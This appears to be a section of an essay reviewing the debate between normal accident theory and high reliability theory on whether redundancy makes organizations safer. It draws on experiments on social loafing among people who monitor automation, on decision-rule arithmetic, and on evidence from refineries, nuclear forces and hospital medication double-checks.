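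Everyday examples of overcompensation need similar caution. *With safety and security, more can be less* states that people drive faster when cars have seat belts, but cites no study. It also blames shirking for the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, whose switches were apparently upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the spacecraft's reviews, and the commentary suggests that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to notice the error. It is just as possible that none of the reviews covered the switches.

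### Do two people see more than one?

Psychologists call this kind of shirking social loafing and have studied it since nineteenth-century rope-pulling experiments. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* explains that a group may pull less than the total its members pull alone because they coordinate badly, not because they are lazy. Experiments on monitoring avoid that problem because two people can watch the same instruments without coordinating.

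Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 144 students used a simplified flight simulator, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automatic aid indicated when to respond to events, but it failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number, though Skitka gave no effect size for the comparison.

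The result is discouraging for two-person crews, but the second person was not a full backup. Only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the screen. Skitka did not measure how much each person checked, so the co-pilots may have been distracted rather than relying on their partners. A parallel NASA study tested professional pilots only in pairs, so it had no solo pilots for comparison.

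In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) gave 36 people three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, one of which was to check 144 decisions by an automatic controller against the raw data. People who were solely responsible fully checked 112 decisions on average, while those who thought a partner was checking the same decisions fully checked 85, about 25 percent fewer. Sharing the job accounted for 13 percent of the variation in checking between people (a partial eta squared of 0.13), close to what psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

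Pairs checked 125 decisions on average, counting each decision that at least one member checked. This was 13 more than a person working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person. But two independent people who each checked as much as the solo participants would have covered about 137 decisions between them, which suggests that loafing removed about half of the expected gain. An experiment with 36 people is too small to distinguish half the gain from none. The controller never made a mistake during the experiment, so the results measure effort but not detection of errors.

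In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek ran two more experiments of this kind and measured, among other things, how many of the controller's failures people detected. People who shared the job and expected only a team score found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and the combined results of a pair were no better than one person's. When people who shared the job expected feedback on their own performance, they individually did about as well as people working alone, so pairs found more failures than one person did.

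Checking one after the other produced better results. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search blurry images for a rare letter, a task that imitated how radiologists read breast scans. In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither inspector in a pair could see the other's findings, and nobody slackened measurably. Pairs found 71 percent of the targets and people working alone found 40 percent, a very large effect (partial eta squared 0.57). At the solo rate, two people working independently would together have found about 64 percent. False alarms were rare, but pairs raised more of them, about 3.0 per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

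In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were correct for the first 240 images and missing for the last 80, as if a reliable colleague had stopped paying attention. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone was not significant. When the marks disappeared, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine remaining targets, people working alone found 3.2, and pairs found 6.1. Cymek calculated the pairs' results by combining those of people who had never exchanged any findings, although each person believed the partner was real.

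The difference from the chemical plant may be due to workload. Cymek reports that in an earlier study with three simultaneous tasks, second checkers cut their own checking substantially only when they could see a very reliable colleague's decisions. People with several tasks may take time from whichever one someone else appears to have finished. Hiding the first result removes that temptation, but workplaces often fail to do so. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports observational data in which only about 1 percent of nurses' double checks were fully independent.

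People may also slacken when their backup is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects on images of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had supposedly inspected them. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks of images, then missed five in the last. People working after it found 3.3 of those five on average, while people working alone found 4.2 (r = 0.29, a small to medium effect). The two groups spent a similar amount of time searching and covered a similar share of each board, so the researchers suspect that people with the robot looked without taking in what they saw. The evidence is weak, because the difference would probably not have been significant in a two-sided test.

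Even so, the robot and the person together did far better than the person alone. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects. If people left those marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, the two together caught about 94, while people working alone caught about 77. People in these experiments often slacken behind a very reliable partner, but they miss little as long as the partner remains reliable, because there is little left to find. Slackening becomes dangerous when the partner gets worse and nobody notices.

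These results give a rough idea of the first step on Sagan's curve. In his model, a second guard lowers each guard's effectiveness by a fifth. In the chemical plant, having a partner reduced checking by a quarter, and in the blind image search it caused no reduction. So the real curve can be steeper at the start than Sagan assumed or flatter than Bunn's gentlest version, depending on how an organization divides the work. None of the experiments showed pairs doing significantly worse than one person, but they didn't test groups of five or six, where Sagan's model predicts that additional people make things worse.

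### Which carrier practices would prevent shirking

Aircraft carriers rely on many people to check the same information, so if backup makes people shirk, it should do so there. Nobody has run these experiments on a carrier, but some practices the Berkeley researchers described resemble conditions that kept people working hard in the laboratory.

The most important safeguard against slackening is probably that others can see who did what. Because each arresting-gear engine has its own team, a wrong setting can be traced to the people who made it, and sailors often earn public praise for rightly stopping flight operations. These arrangements resemble the individual feedback that removed loafing in the 2018 experiments. But accountability may be hard to impose. In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation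 more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. A culture in which sailors feel responsible may therefore be more effective than a rule that assigns them responsibility.

Giving people jobs that only partly overlap should also reduce loafing. People loaf more when their contribution merely repeats someone else's, and most people who serve as backups on an aircraft carrier have jobs of their own and see the situation from a different place. But they are also busy, and a heavy workload seems to make people more likely to neglect a shared task.

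The carrier's constant turnover may help keep experienced sailors alert. Cymek cites an experiment in which second checkers slackened when they followed a highly reliable first checker but not when they followed a less reliable one. With so many beginners aboard, experienced sailors regularly hear mistakes, so they have more reason to keep listening than they would with a crew that almost never made any.

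Other carrier practices could also encourage shirking. When the tower announces an engine setting over an open channel, everyone who might question it has already heard the answer, like the inspectors who saw a colleague's marks. Blind checking would avoid this, but a crew landing jets at short intervals has little time to work out each setting separately and compare the results. The people who are "just watching" in the Combat Direction Center are the most at risk of shirking, because several others share the task and nobody can easily tell whether they are paying attention.

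## Reliability, safety and the two kinds of wrong decision

People who back one another up can all do their jobs properly and still have an accident. Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow and the Berkeley researchers both overlooked this because they assumed that accidents happen when a part or person fails. Leveson and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement over redundancy to that assumption and to loose definitions, including that of "reliability".

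### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

To an engineer, reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, such as deaths. A system can have one without the other.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander had reliable parts but an unsafe design. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which engineers knew to be normal. The software was designed to treat such signals as proof of landing, so it shut down the engines in midair and the lander crashed. The legs, the software and the engines all worked as specified. A second computer running the same software would have made the same decision. A backup might have helped only if it had used different evidence, such as altitude.

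A system can also be safe but unreliable. Leveson and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is never built, which produces no chemicals but also poisons nobody. The Gothenburg railway signals are a more practical example. They turned red whenever their two programs disagreed, which delayed trains, but a delay is much less dangerous than a wrong green light.

Leveson and colleagues accuse the Berkeley group of assuming that no accidents will happen if every person and component performs reliably. Dulac and colleagues add that the group praises operators who break a rule to prevent an accident and calls them reliable, when they are "unreliable but safe". By the same definitions, the operators at Three Mile Island, who did what they had been trained to do, were reliable but unsafe.

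This criticism is partly about vocabulary. The Berkeley researchers called an organization highly reliable if it hardly ever had a serious failure, which is close to what engineers mean by safe. They could use the two words almost interchangeably because of the organizations they chose. Air traffic control's task is to keep aircraft apart, so doing it well is nearly the same as avoiding harm. But a chemical company's task is to make chemicals, and safety only limits how it may do so, which means its staff can meet every production target while polluting a river.

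The vocabulary causes problems when researchers try to measure reliability. Under Roberts's test, an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues object that a dangerous activity could arguably fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organization with a fatal accident every day could pass the test. They recommend comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period instead.

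Perrow's definitions also depend on failure. He defined an accident as a failure that damages more than one unit of a system and disrupts its output. Leveson and colleagues point out that, under this definition, an event that killed hundreds of people would not be an accident if it left the system undamaged. But this criticism does not refute Perrow's main argument. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because of an unforeseen interaction in a system with no time to recover, which fits his theory well if "failures" is widened to include normal events with unexpected effects. The case even strengthens his view of redundancy, since duplicating working parts does not prevent a dangerous interaction between them.

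### Three things called redundancy

"Redundancy" covers at least three arrangements: spare hardware, such as a second pump; duplicate approvers, who must all agree before something happens; and colleagues with slack, who have time to spare and know enough about one another's work to notice a mistake or take over.

Roberts contrasted technical redundancy with personnel redundancy, in which an organization duplicates people's functions, for example by having more than one person carry out a safety check. Personnel redundancy in this sense covers both duplicate approvers and colleagues with slack. An approver has a fixed place in a procedure and must respond every time, while a colleague with slack has another job and steps in only when something seems wrong. La Porte and Consolini defined redundancy more broadly, as an organization's ability to get a task done if the unit responsible "fails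 or falters", which an organization could have without any duplicates.

Perrow writes mainly about hardware, including safety devices. Sagan writes about human guards, but in his formula he treats them like backup pumps, since any one of them can do the whole job. The Berkeley researchers were most interested in colleagues with spare capacity, such as the controllers who gather around a busy screen.

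An objection to one of these arrangements may not apply to the others. A colleague listening to a radio channel does not add a hydraulic line that a flying fragment could cut. Social shirking does not affect redundant pumps, and it is probably worst among approvers who merely repeat one another's work. A shared misconception can make any of the three fail, as when both of Eastern's mechanics believed that somebody else had fitted the seals.

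Colleagues with slack can also notice conflicts between decisions, which spare hardware cannot do. Leveson and colleagues write that redundancy will not prevent accidents in which no component fails at random. They cite the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where different people made decisions about the design of the ship, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision was reasonable from its maker's point of view, but the combination was deadly. Adding a second person to any one of those jobs would have achieved little, but somebody who understood two or three of them might have seen the conflict. Carrier crews acquire that kind of knowledge by changing posts.

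Leveson and colleagues doubt that people on the front line usually know enough about the whole system to do this. They also cite Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers are responsible for the same process. Each may think another is acting, or their actions may conflict. Overlapping knowledge therefore helps people find dangerous combinations, but sharing responsibility for a process can create them unless it is clear who acts.

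### Approving the unsafe and blocking the safe

Landau's arithmetic covers only the failure to get a job done, but a decision can fail in two ways. An agency that approves rocket launches can approve an unsafe launch or block a safe one. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) extends Landau's theory to both errors, which statisticians call type I and type II, and applies it to NASA before and after the accident.

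Suppose three people check each proposed action. Each wrongly approves 10 percent of unsafe actions and wrongly blocks 5 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If all three must approve, an unsafe action passes only when all three are wrong, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. A safe action passes only when all three are right, so the chance of blocking it is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143. If approval from any one person is enough, the chance of passing an unsafe action is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, and the chance of blocking a safe one is 0.05³ = 0.000125. The table also includes a single checker and a majority vote.

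| Rule | Unsafe actions that pass | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one may approve | 27.1% | 0.01% |

With the same three checkers, an organization can therefore be a hundred times less likely to approve something unsafe than with one checker, or almost three times more likely. The number of checkers alone is not enough to determine whether redundancy has made the organization safer.

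A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker, but it is not always the best rule. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 proposals are unsafe. Requiring all three approvals instead of two stops about 2.7 more unsafe actions, but it also blocks about 1,340 more safe ones. Requiring all three is worthwhile only if the average unsafe action does about 500 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe one. That may well be true of a space shuttle launch. Letting any one person approve is better than a majority vote only if an unsafe action does less than about three times as much harm as a wrongful block.

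Officials may disagree about how much harm each kind of wrong decision does, and outsiders may press them to avoid both. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* compares NASA with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Politicians tell the FDA not to hold back valuable new technologies, but they also expect it to prevent any major accident. Blocking a new AIDS drug can lead to deaths, just as approving an unsafe one can, so requiring more approvals is not necessarily the cautious choice.

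The early Soviet army illustrates the drawback of requiring everyone's approval. According to Blanken and Lepore, the Bolsheviks attached political commissars to army officers, whose orders were valid only if a commissar had countersigned them. This made disloyal orders less likely to take effect, but it also limited the officers' freedom to act. The conflict between political control and military efficiency lasted through the Second World War.

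On an aircraft carrier, anyone who sees danger can stop a landing, so a landing goes ahead only if nobody objects. If a dozen people each independently objected to 5 percent of safe landings, the crew would wave off about 46 percent of them. To keep the total below 5 percent, each person would have to object wrongly less than about 0.4 percent of the time. Giving many people a veto therefore works only if they are well trained or if stopping does little harm. Both are true on carriers, but at a busy airport an unnecessary stop can itself be dangerous.

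Spare hardware involves the same choice. During the Cuban missile crisis, if officers believed any radar that gave a warning, an extra radar made the United States less likely to miss an attack. If they waited for the radars to agree, it made a false alarm less likely. Adding a radar could not reduce both risks unless officers had a good rule for combining the reports. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* analyzes the whole range of structures from the most centralized to the most decentralized, and proves that designers can arrange fallible people to maximize an organization's reliability.

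### If the checkers are not independent

The figures in the table assume independent errors. A fifth of each checker's errors might instead be shared by all three, for example because they read the same misleading report. When all three must approve, about 2 percent of unsafe actions would then pass, twenty times as many as with independent errors. The share of safe actions blocked would fall only from 14 to about 12 percent. Three approvers would be about a fifth as likely as a single checker to pass an unsafe action, rather than a hundredth as likely, and would still block more than twice as many safe ones.

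Social shirking has a smaller effect in this example. If the three remain independent, each would have to approve more than 46 percent of unsafe actions, up from 10 percent, before the group did worse than one careful checker. Given the experiments on shared checking, shirking that severe seems unlikely in a group of three. However, a group that relies on the same unexamined report could have both problems.

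A rule that requires everyone's approval also has to be followed under pressure. Such a rule would have stopped the Challenger launch, because Morton Thiokol's engineers objected to it. But their managers could overrule them, so the engineers' review did not provide an additional safeguard.

### When a second unit is worth its cost

Even a backup that does no harm may cost more than it is worth. Blanken and Lepore give a simple rule for military units, which applies to other backups too. Suppose a task is worth V, each unit costs C and succeeds with probability p, and one success is enough. One unit has an expected payoff of pV − C. With two independent units, the chance that at least one succeeds is p(2 − p), so the second is worth its cost if

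(1 − p)pV > C.

If a unit succeeds 90 percent of the time, a second one adds 9 percent of the task's value and a third only 0.9 percent. A second unit adds the most, 25 percent, when each succeeds half the time. It adds little when the units almost always succeed or almost always fail.

Blanken and Lepore also consider a second unit of a different kind that has the same success rate and succeeds whenever the first fails. The second unit then adds (1 − p)V, because the task is certain to get done. This is possible only if each unit succeeds at least half the time. At a 90 percent success rate, the gain rises only from 9 to 10 percent of V, but at 50 percent it doubles from 25 to 50 percent. One of their examples is a country that can destroy tanks with aircraft and with ground forces. Bad weather grounds the aircraft in winter, and mud stops the ground forces in spring.

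Organizations also acquire backups for reasons unrelated to the task. In the 1950s the US Air Force and the Army each developed a medium-range ballistic missile, the Thor and the Jupiter, which one general called "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet." Blanken and Lepore attribute such waste to agencies that want to grow and know more than their political superiors about what is needed.

Rivalry can be useful when superiors cannot judge an expert's claim. The United States founded the Lawrence Livermore laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. When the Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, the Los Alamos representatives said it was impossible. Edward Teller promised Livermore could deliver it in five years, and the Navy tested the missile in 1962. Landau wanted rival strategies for much the same reason.

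A customer with two laboratories needs only one of them to say yes. That protects against an expert who is too quick to say no, but it would be a poor way to find out whether something was safe, because the more cautious expert would always be overruled.

Perrow's argument requires one more term in the formula. Let H be the expected damage that the second unit itself causes, for example by exploding or by confusing the operators. The second unit is then worth having only if

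(1 − p)pV > C + H.

Common-mode failures reduce the left side of this inequality, while overcompensation and harmful interactions increase H. If H is greater than (1 − p)pV, the second unit is not worth adding even if it is free. Perrow and Sagan think this is sometimes true of complex, tightly coupled systems. La Porte, Rochlin and Roberts studied crews who seemed to keep H small, but the researchers never measured it.

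### How far the theories can be reconciled

Several authors have tried to show that the two theories are compatible. Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, called the debate a deadlock and examined how complexity and tight coupling affect organizations' strategies for becoming reliable, and how those strategies affect complexity and coupling. He found that the theories sometimes conflict and sometimes reach similar conclusions about the same event or safety problem, so each could borrow from the other. This is reasonable, but the theories can agree about many accidents and still disagree about whether to install another backup.

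Perrow also argued that no organization can control a system that is both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, sets out his reasoning. Interactive complexity produces surprises that no procedure covers, so people close to the work need freedom to respond. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so someone at the center must be in charge. A system with both properties therefore needs an organization that is both decentralized and centralized, which Perrow concluded is impossible.

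High reliability theorists answer that organizations can combine central and local control. According to Haavik's (2021) summary of their view in *Debates and politics in safety science*, leaders centrally set the premises for decisions, and people on the spot then make the decisions. On an aircraft carrier, for example, sailors share the same training, and a rule allows any of them to stop a landing. This answers Perrow's claim that the two kinds of control cannot coexist. But premises taught in advance may not suit an accident that nobody imagined, and at Three Mile Island they did not.

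Another way to reconcile the theories is to treat complexity and coupling as conditions that change from day to day. SINTEF reports Weick's analysis of the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife in 1977. The airport was unusually crowded, the aircraft were very large for its narrow runway, and visibility was poor. Weick argued that communication errors then made the system even more complex and tightly coupled. On this view, high reliability theory could describe an airport well on most days, while normal accident theory could describe it well when conditions are at their worst.

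A blowout on the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A shows what such a change can do to backups. The people who planned the work on the well did not consider it particularly complex or dangerous. Once gas was rising through the sea around the platform, the crew needed the main power supply to force heavy drilling mud into the well, but it had to be shut off in case it ignited the gas. The same risk kept a supply vessel from bringing more mud. Any calculation that treated the power supply and the vessel as independent resources would have been badly wrong that day, even if it had been accurate the day before.

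This approach explains more cases but makes the theories harder to test, because after any accident someone can say that the system had become complex and tightly coupled shortly before it. Haavik found in 2021 that the debate had persisted for years with little progress. Critics he cites say the debate's central terms are still imprecise, even though the two camps argued publicly in 1994.

Clearer definitions would resolve some of the disagreement. Perrow could accept that colleagues with slack make an aircraft carrier safer, because he recommends slack, and the Berkeley researchers could agree that a third identical hydraulic line in the same part of a fuselage adds little. Both sides could do this without giving up their theories, and neither needs to claim that redundancy is always good or always bad.

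Perrow and the high reliability theorists would still disagree about complex, tightly coupled systems that cannot easily be simplified. For such a system, someone has to judge whether the damage a new backup might do, H, is smaller than the damage it would prevent. Perrow doubts that anyone can make that judgment well, because H comes largely from interactions nobody has thought of. High reliability theorists have more confidence in people who keep looking for surprises and have the time and authority to act on them. How much confidence such people deserve also depends on whether their organization will keep paying for training and spare capacity during long periods when nothing goes wrong.

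## What evidence could settle the dispute

Perrow and the high reliability theorists have argued about redundancy for some forty years, mostly through case histories. These have changed few minds because each side can explain the same events. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash proves Perrow right, or whether the long decline in crashes proves the high reliability theorists right. They add that a reader could take the near misses in Sagan's book on nuclear weapons as evidence of luck or of a robust, well-defended system.

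### Why case histories have not settled it

Perrow's supporters emphasize the failure in a near miss, while his critics emphasize the recovery. To tell whether luck or the safeguards prevented an accident, an investigator would have to know how many safeguards were left when the trouble ended and how likely each was to work, but accident files rarely contain that information.

An event supports one theory over another only if it would have been less likely if the other were true. Suppose a follower of Perrow thinks there is a 95 percent chance of finding several near misses in a large military archive, and a high reliability theorist thinks the chance is 90 percent. Finding them should shift the odds toward Perrow's theory by a factor of only 95/90, about 1.06.

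Perrow's chart of industries has a different weakness. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reprint, he concedes that he may have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. For example, if air traffic control has few accidents, an analyst may assume that it cannot be very complex or tightly coupled, and then look for evidence to support that assumption. Perrow saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity", because he had developed the scheme by examining many systems. He thought a proper test would need systems that were not on the chart and data based on more rigorous concepts.

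Accident rates do not closely follow Perrow's chart. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, but commercial aviation has a very low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mining is fairly low on the chart and has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues argue that such comparisons mean little unless the hazards are similar. A factory that makes toxic chemicals is more dangerous than one that makes teddy bears, however simple its processes are. A fair test would therefore compare systems with the same hazard but different levels of complexity and coupling.

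The Berkeley studies cannot provide that comparison, because the group chose organizations that it already considered successful.

### Sagan's test and the 1994 exchange

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tried to test the two theories against each other on a single organization. He chose the US nuclear forces because they seemed likely to support high reliability theory. They had discipline, money and layers of redundancy, their leaders had strong reasons to put safety first, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. Sagan called them a "tough test" for Perrow's theory, which would prove "even stronger than previously estimated" if it did well there. He worked out what each theory implied about redundancy, the priority of safety and learning from mistakes, then compared these implications with formerly classified records. According to Sammarco, a mining safety engineer who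 reviewed attempts to validate Perrow's theory, Sagan found strong support for it, contrary to his initial beliefs.

Sagan's study was better designed than a collection of accidents because he picked a case that seemed to favor high reliability theory. But the case was a tough test only if the outcome was an accidental war, which had not happened. Close calls were much easier to find. A search through decades of records from a force with thousands of weapons will probably turn up some, and a longer search will turn up more. Neither theory specified how many to expect. Sagan would have needed a count of dangerous operations, or the records of a comparable force with less redundancy, to show that the number was high.

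In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a debate about the book. La Porte denied that his group competed with Perrow in a comment titled *A Strawman Speaks Up*. Perrow replied, La Porte and Rochlin wrote a rejoinder, and Sagan contributed an article. Bourrier reports that Perrow suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or becoming too close to the crews they studied to judge them objectively.

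The two camps' evidence also had opposite gaps. Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, many written after something had gone wrong, that leave out the ordinary days when a safeguard worked. The Berkeley observers saw those days, but someone who spends a few weeks on a ship will probably not see a rare failure.

If La Porte's group claimed only to describe how certain organizations work, as he says, then Sagan's near misses could not refute it, nor could the successes it described refute Perrow. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute because he expects system accidents to be rare, so a long period without one is consistent with his theory.

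### What a clean record proves

Suppose an operation fails with probability p each time and the trials are independent. The chance of N successes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N.

If no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. None of the million arresting-gear settings on the Enterprise is known to have caused the loss of an aircraft, but at that confidence level this record cannot rule out a true rate of nearly three losses per million.

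The same rule weakens the argument from nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues cite more than 60 years without an accidental detonation. By the 3/N rule, 60 such years give an upper limit of 5 percent a year on the chance of a detonation, or one every 20 years. Counting weapons instead of years gives a tiny limit for each weapon, but multiplying it by the number of weapons gives the same total. However one counts the trials, a record with no failures is still consistent with about three failures in another period of the same length.

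Real trials are seldom independent, since landings on the same day share a crew, weather and equipment. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each batch and ρ measures how similar results within a batch are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they all succeed or fail together. Suppose a crew made a million settings in daily batches of 400, and ρ was only 0.01. They would be worth about 200,000 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise from 3 to 15 failures per million. Even this assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, so a peacetime record is weak evidence about war.

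### Measuring complexity in refineries and software

Oil refineries suit a test of Perrow's theory because they share the same hazards, differ in design, and have accidents often enough for researchers to count them. Frederick Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that researchers had very rarely tested the theory since 1984. In the dissertation behind this work, according to Sammarco, Wolf studied 36 refineries operating from 1992 to 1997.

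Wolf estimated each refinery's interactive complexity from the number of states it could be in. A refinery has several process units, each unit has points where operators monitor and control it, and each point has parameters such as flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf multiplied the numbers of possible states of all the parameters to get an index of complexity. For example, a refinery with two units, three control points per unit, two parameters per point and three states per parameter (low, normal and high) has 3¹² = 531,441 possible states. One more control point would multiply this by nine.

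Wolf measured coupling by the type of manufacturing process, classing continuous processes as more tightly coupled than batch and semi-continuous ones, which allow more freedom in timing and sequence. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions.

Wolf's result supports Perrow better than the original chart does, because Wolf measured complexity from the plants' design and not from their accidents. However, a refinery with more units also has more pipes and valves that can leak, so the extra releases may not have come from unforeseen interactions. The result also cannot show whether redundancy helps, because a spare pump with its own controls would raise the complexity index even if it prevented a release every year.

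In a later study of 70 refineries, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) found a significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. He suggested that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as the manufacturing process. This fits the Berkeley researchers' observation that slack costs money. But *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which covers the same number of refineries over the same five years, reports no significant relationship between releases and capital spending on health, environment and safety. Having resources to spare may therefore matter more than buying safety equipment, although neither finding comes from an experiment.

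Software allows a more controlled comparison. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Sammarco modeled the requirements of an office lighting system as a network of connected variables. He calculated 15 measures of three properties that Perrow associates with complexity: interconnections, common-mode connections and multiple control parameters. Thirty-two volunteers then used a more complex and a simpler version of the system in three scenarios, half of them in one order and half in another. Sammarco discarded four people's answers, which consisted almost entirely of top ratings and contradicted what observers had seen.

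The remaining 28 people found the complex version much less predictable. On a five-point scale, its median rating was between 2.4 and 2.6 in the three scenarios, compared with 4.4 to 5.0 for the simpler version. Five of the 15 measures correlated with people's ratings of the system, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.54.

Sammarco's method offers a way to avoid the circularity in Perrow's argument, because an engineer can apply it before a system is built, without waiting for an accident. But he measured opinions of office lights, not accidents, and did not measure coupling. Neither he nor Wolf tested redundancy by adding a backup to some systems and not others.

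### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. Nurses give enough doses and make enough errors for researchers to compare work with and without the check, but there is still surprisingly little evidence on whether the check helps.

The newest review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, appeared in April 2026 and covers 14 studies. Ten examined why nurses do or do not double-check, and four examined ways to make them do it more often. The review relies on earlier research for evidence on whether double-checking works, especially a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, which identified three good-quality studies. One found that double-checking was associated with fewer errors, one found no association, and one reported only how often nurses did it. The 2020 review concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

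*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a 2025 review, cites Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking "is not an effective intervention" for reducing errors. That is a stronger claim than theirs. They found a lack of good studies, which does not show that double-checking fails.

*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that came close to a useful experiment by letting one nurse give medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four administration errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. If the number of doses was about the same, figures this small are consistent with anything from about one sixth as many errors under single-checking to nearly four times as many. The figures also include only reported errors, and a second nurse might have reported some that the first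 did not.

Observational studies have larger samples, but they are subject to two opposing selection biases, and nobody knows which is larger. Nurses sometimes skip the check when a dose seems low-risk, which leaves the more dangerous doses in the checked group and makes checking look less effective than it is. They also skip it when they are busy or cannot find a colleague. Busy shifts probably produce more errors, so these skipped checks make checking look more effective than it is.

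These biases make the favorable results hard to interpret. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that double-checking reduced the risk of omitted doses by 30 percent. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of public and private hospitals, found that errors were less likely to be harmful when two people had checked the medicine. But the audit examined errors that had already happened, so it cannot show how many errors double-checking prevented.

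Results unfavorable to redundancy have the same weakness. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed drug preparation in 89 Italian units. Among units where a second nurse checked only high-risk drugs, 71 percent reported at least five errors a year, compared with 27 percent of those that checked every drug and 38 percent of those that checked none. The difference between checking every drug and checking none could easily be due to chance. Partial checking might confuse staff about which drugs need a check, as Perrow might expect. But it is equally possible that units introduced the check because they had many errors, or that careful units record more of them.

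Many of these studies may not have actually compared one check with two, because a hospital can require double-checking without much of it being done. Observers have found that nurses carry out the required check for between about half and nearly all doses, and that very few of those checks are fully independent. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 simulation with planted errors and hazards, participants correctly handled a median of six out of eight. But they completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check, and only 55 percent noticed a documented allergy.

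Random assignment removes the selection problem. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient. Double-checking raised detection of a planted dosage error from 9 to 33 percent, and of a wrong vial from 54 to 100 percent. With so few pairs, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The trial also measured the benefit of double-checks only when nurses perform them, which they often do not do in practice.

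Michal Tamuz and Michael Harrison applied both theories to double-checking in *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2006). They took from high reliability theory the warning that a routine check can make people less mindful of risk, and from normal accident theory the warning that sharing the job can dilute each person's responsibility for finding mistakes. Both theories therefore predict that routine double-checks will often disappoint. Weak results from hospitals are evidence against calculating reliability as if two nurses' checks were independent, but they do not favor Perrow over the Berkeley researchers.

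Hospitals have also tried to adopt high reliability practices as a whole. *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, a 2026 review, reports mixed results. In one study, applying the principles was associated with 71 percent fewer hospital-acquired conditions, such as infections and falls, and 32 percent fewer serious safety events. Another found no significant relationship between serious harm and how fully hospitals had adopted the practices overall, although hospitals with a stronger safety culture had less harm. These programs change many things at once, so even the large improvements cannot be credited to redundancy.

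### Where the predictions differ

Both camps accept that a second check usually catches some errors the first missed. They disagree about what else happens when an organization adds, removes or separates checks in a complex, tightly coupled system. The table lists the predictions that follow from each camp's arguments, though neither has stated them in quite this form.

| Change | Perrow and Sagan | High reliability theorists |
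|---|---|---|
| Add a check | New failures and weaker effort may outweigh the errors caught | Total harm falls if people have training, spare time and authority to act |
| Remove a check | Total harm may fall, because work is simpler and responsibility clearer | Total harm rises, especially when demand peaks |
| Make a check independent | More errors are caught, but the check can still interact with the rest of the system | More errors are caught, unless separation stops people from hearing one another's mistakes |

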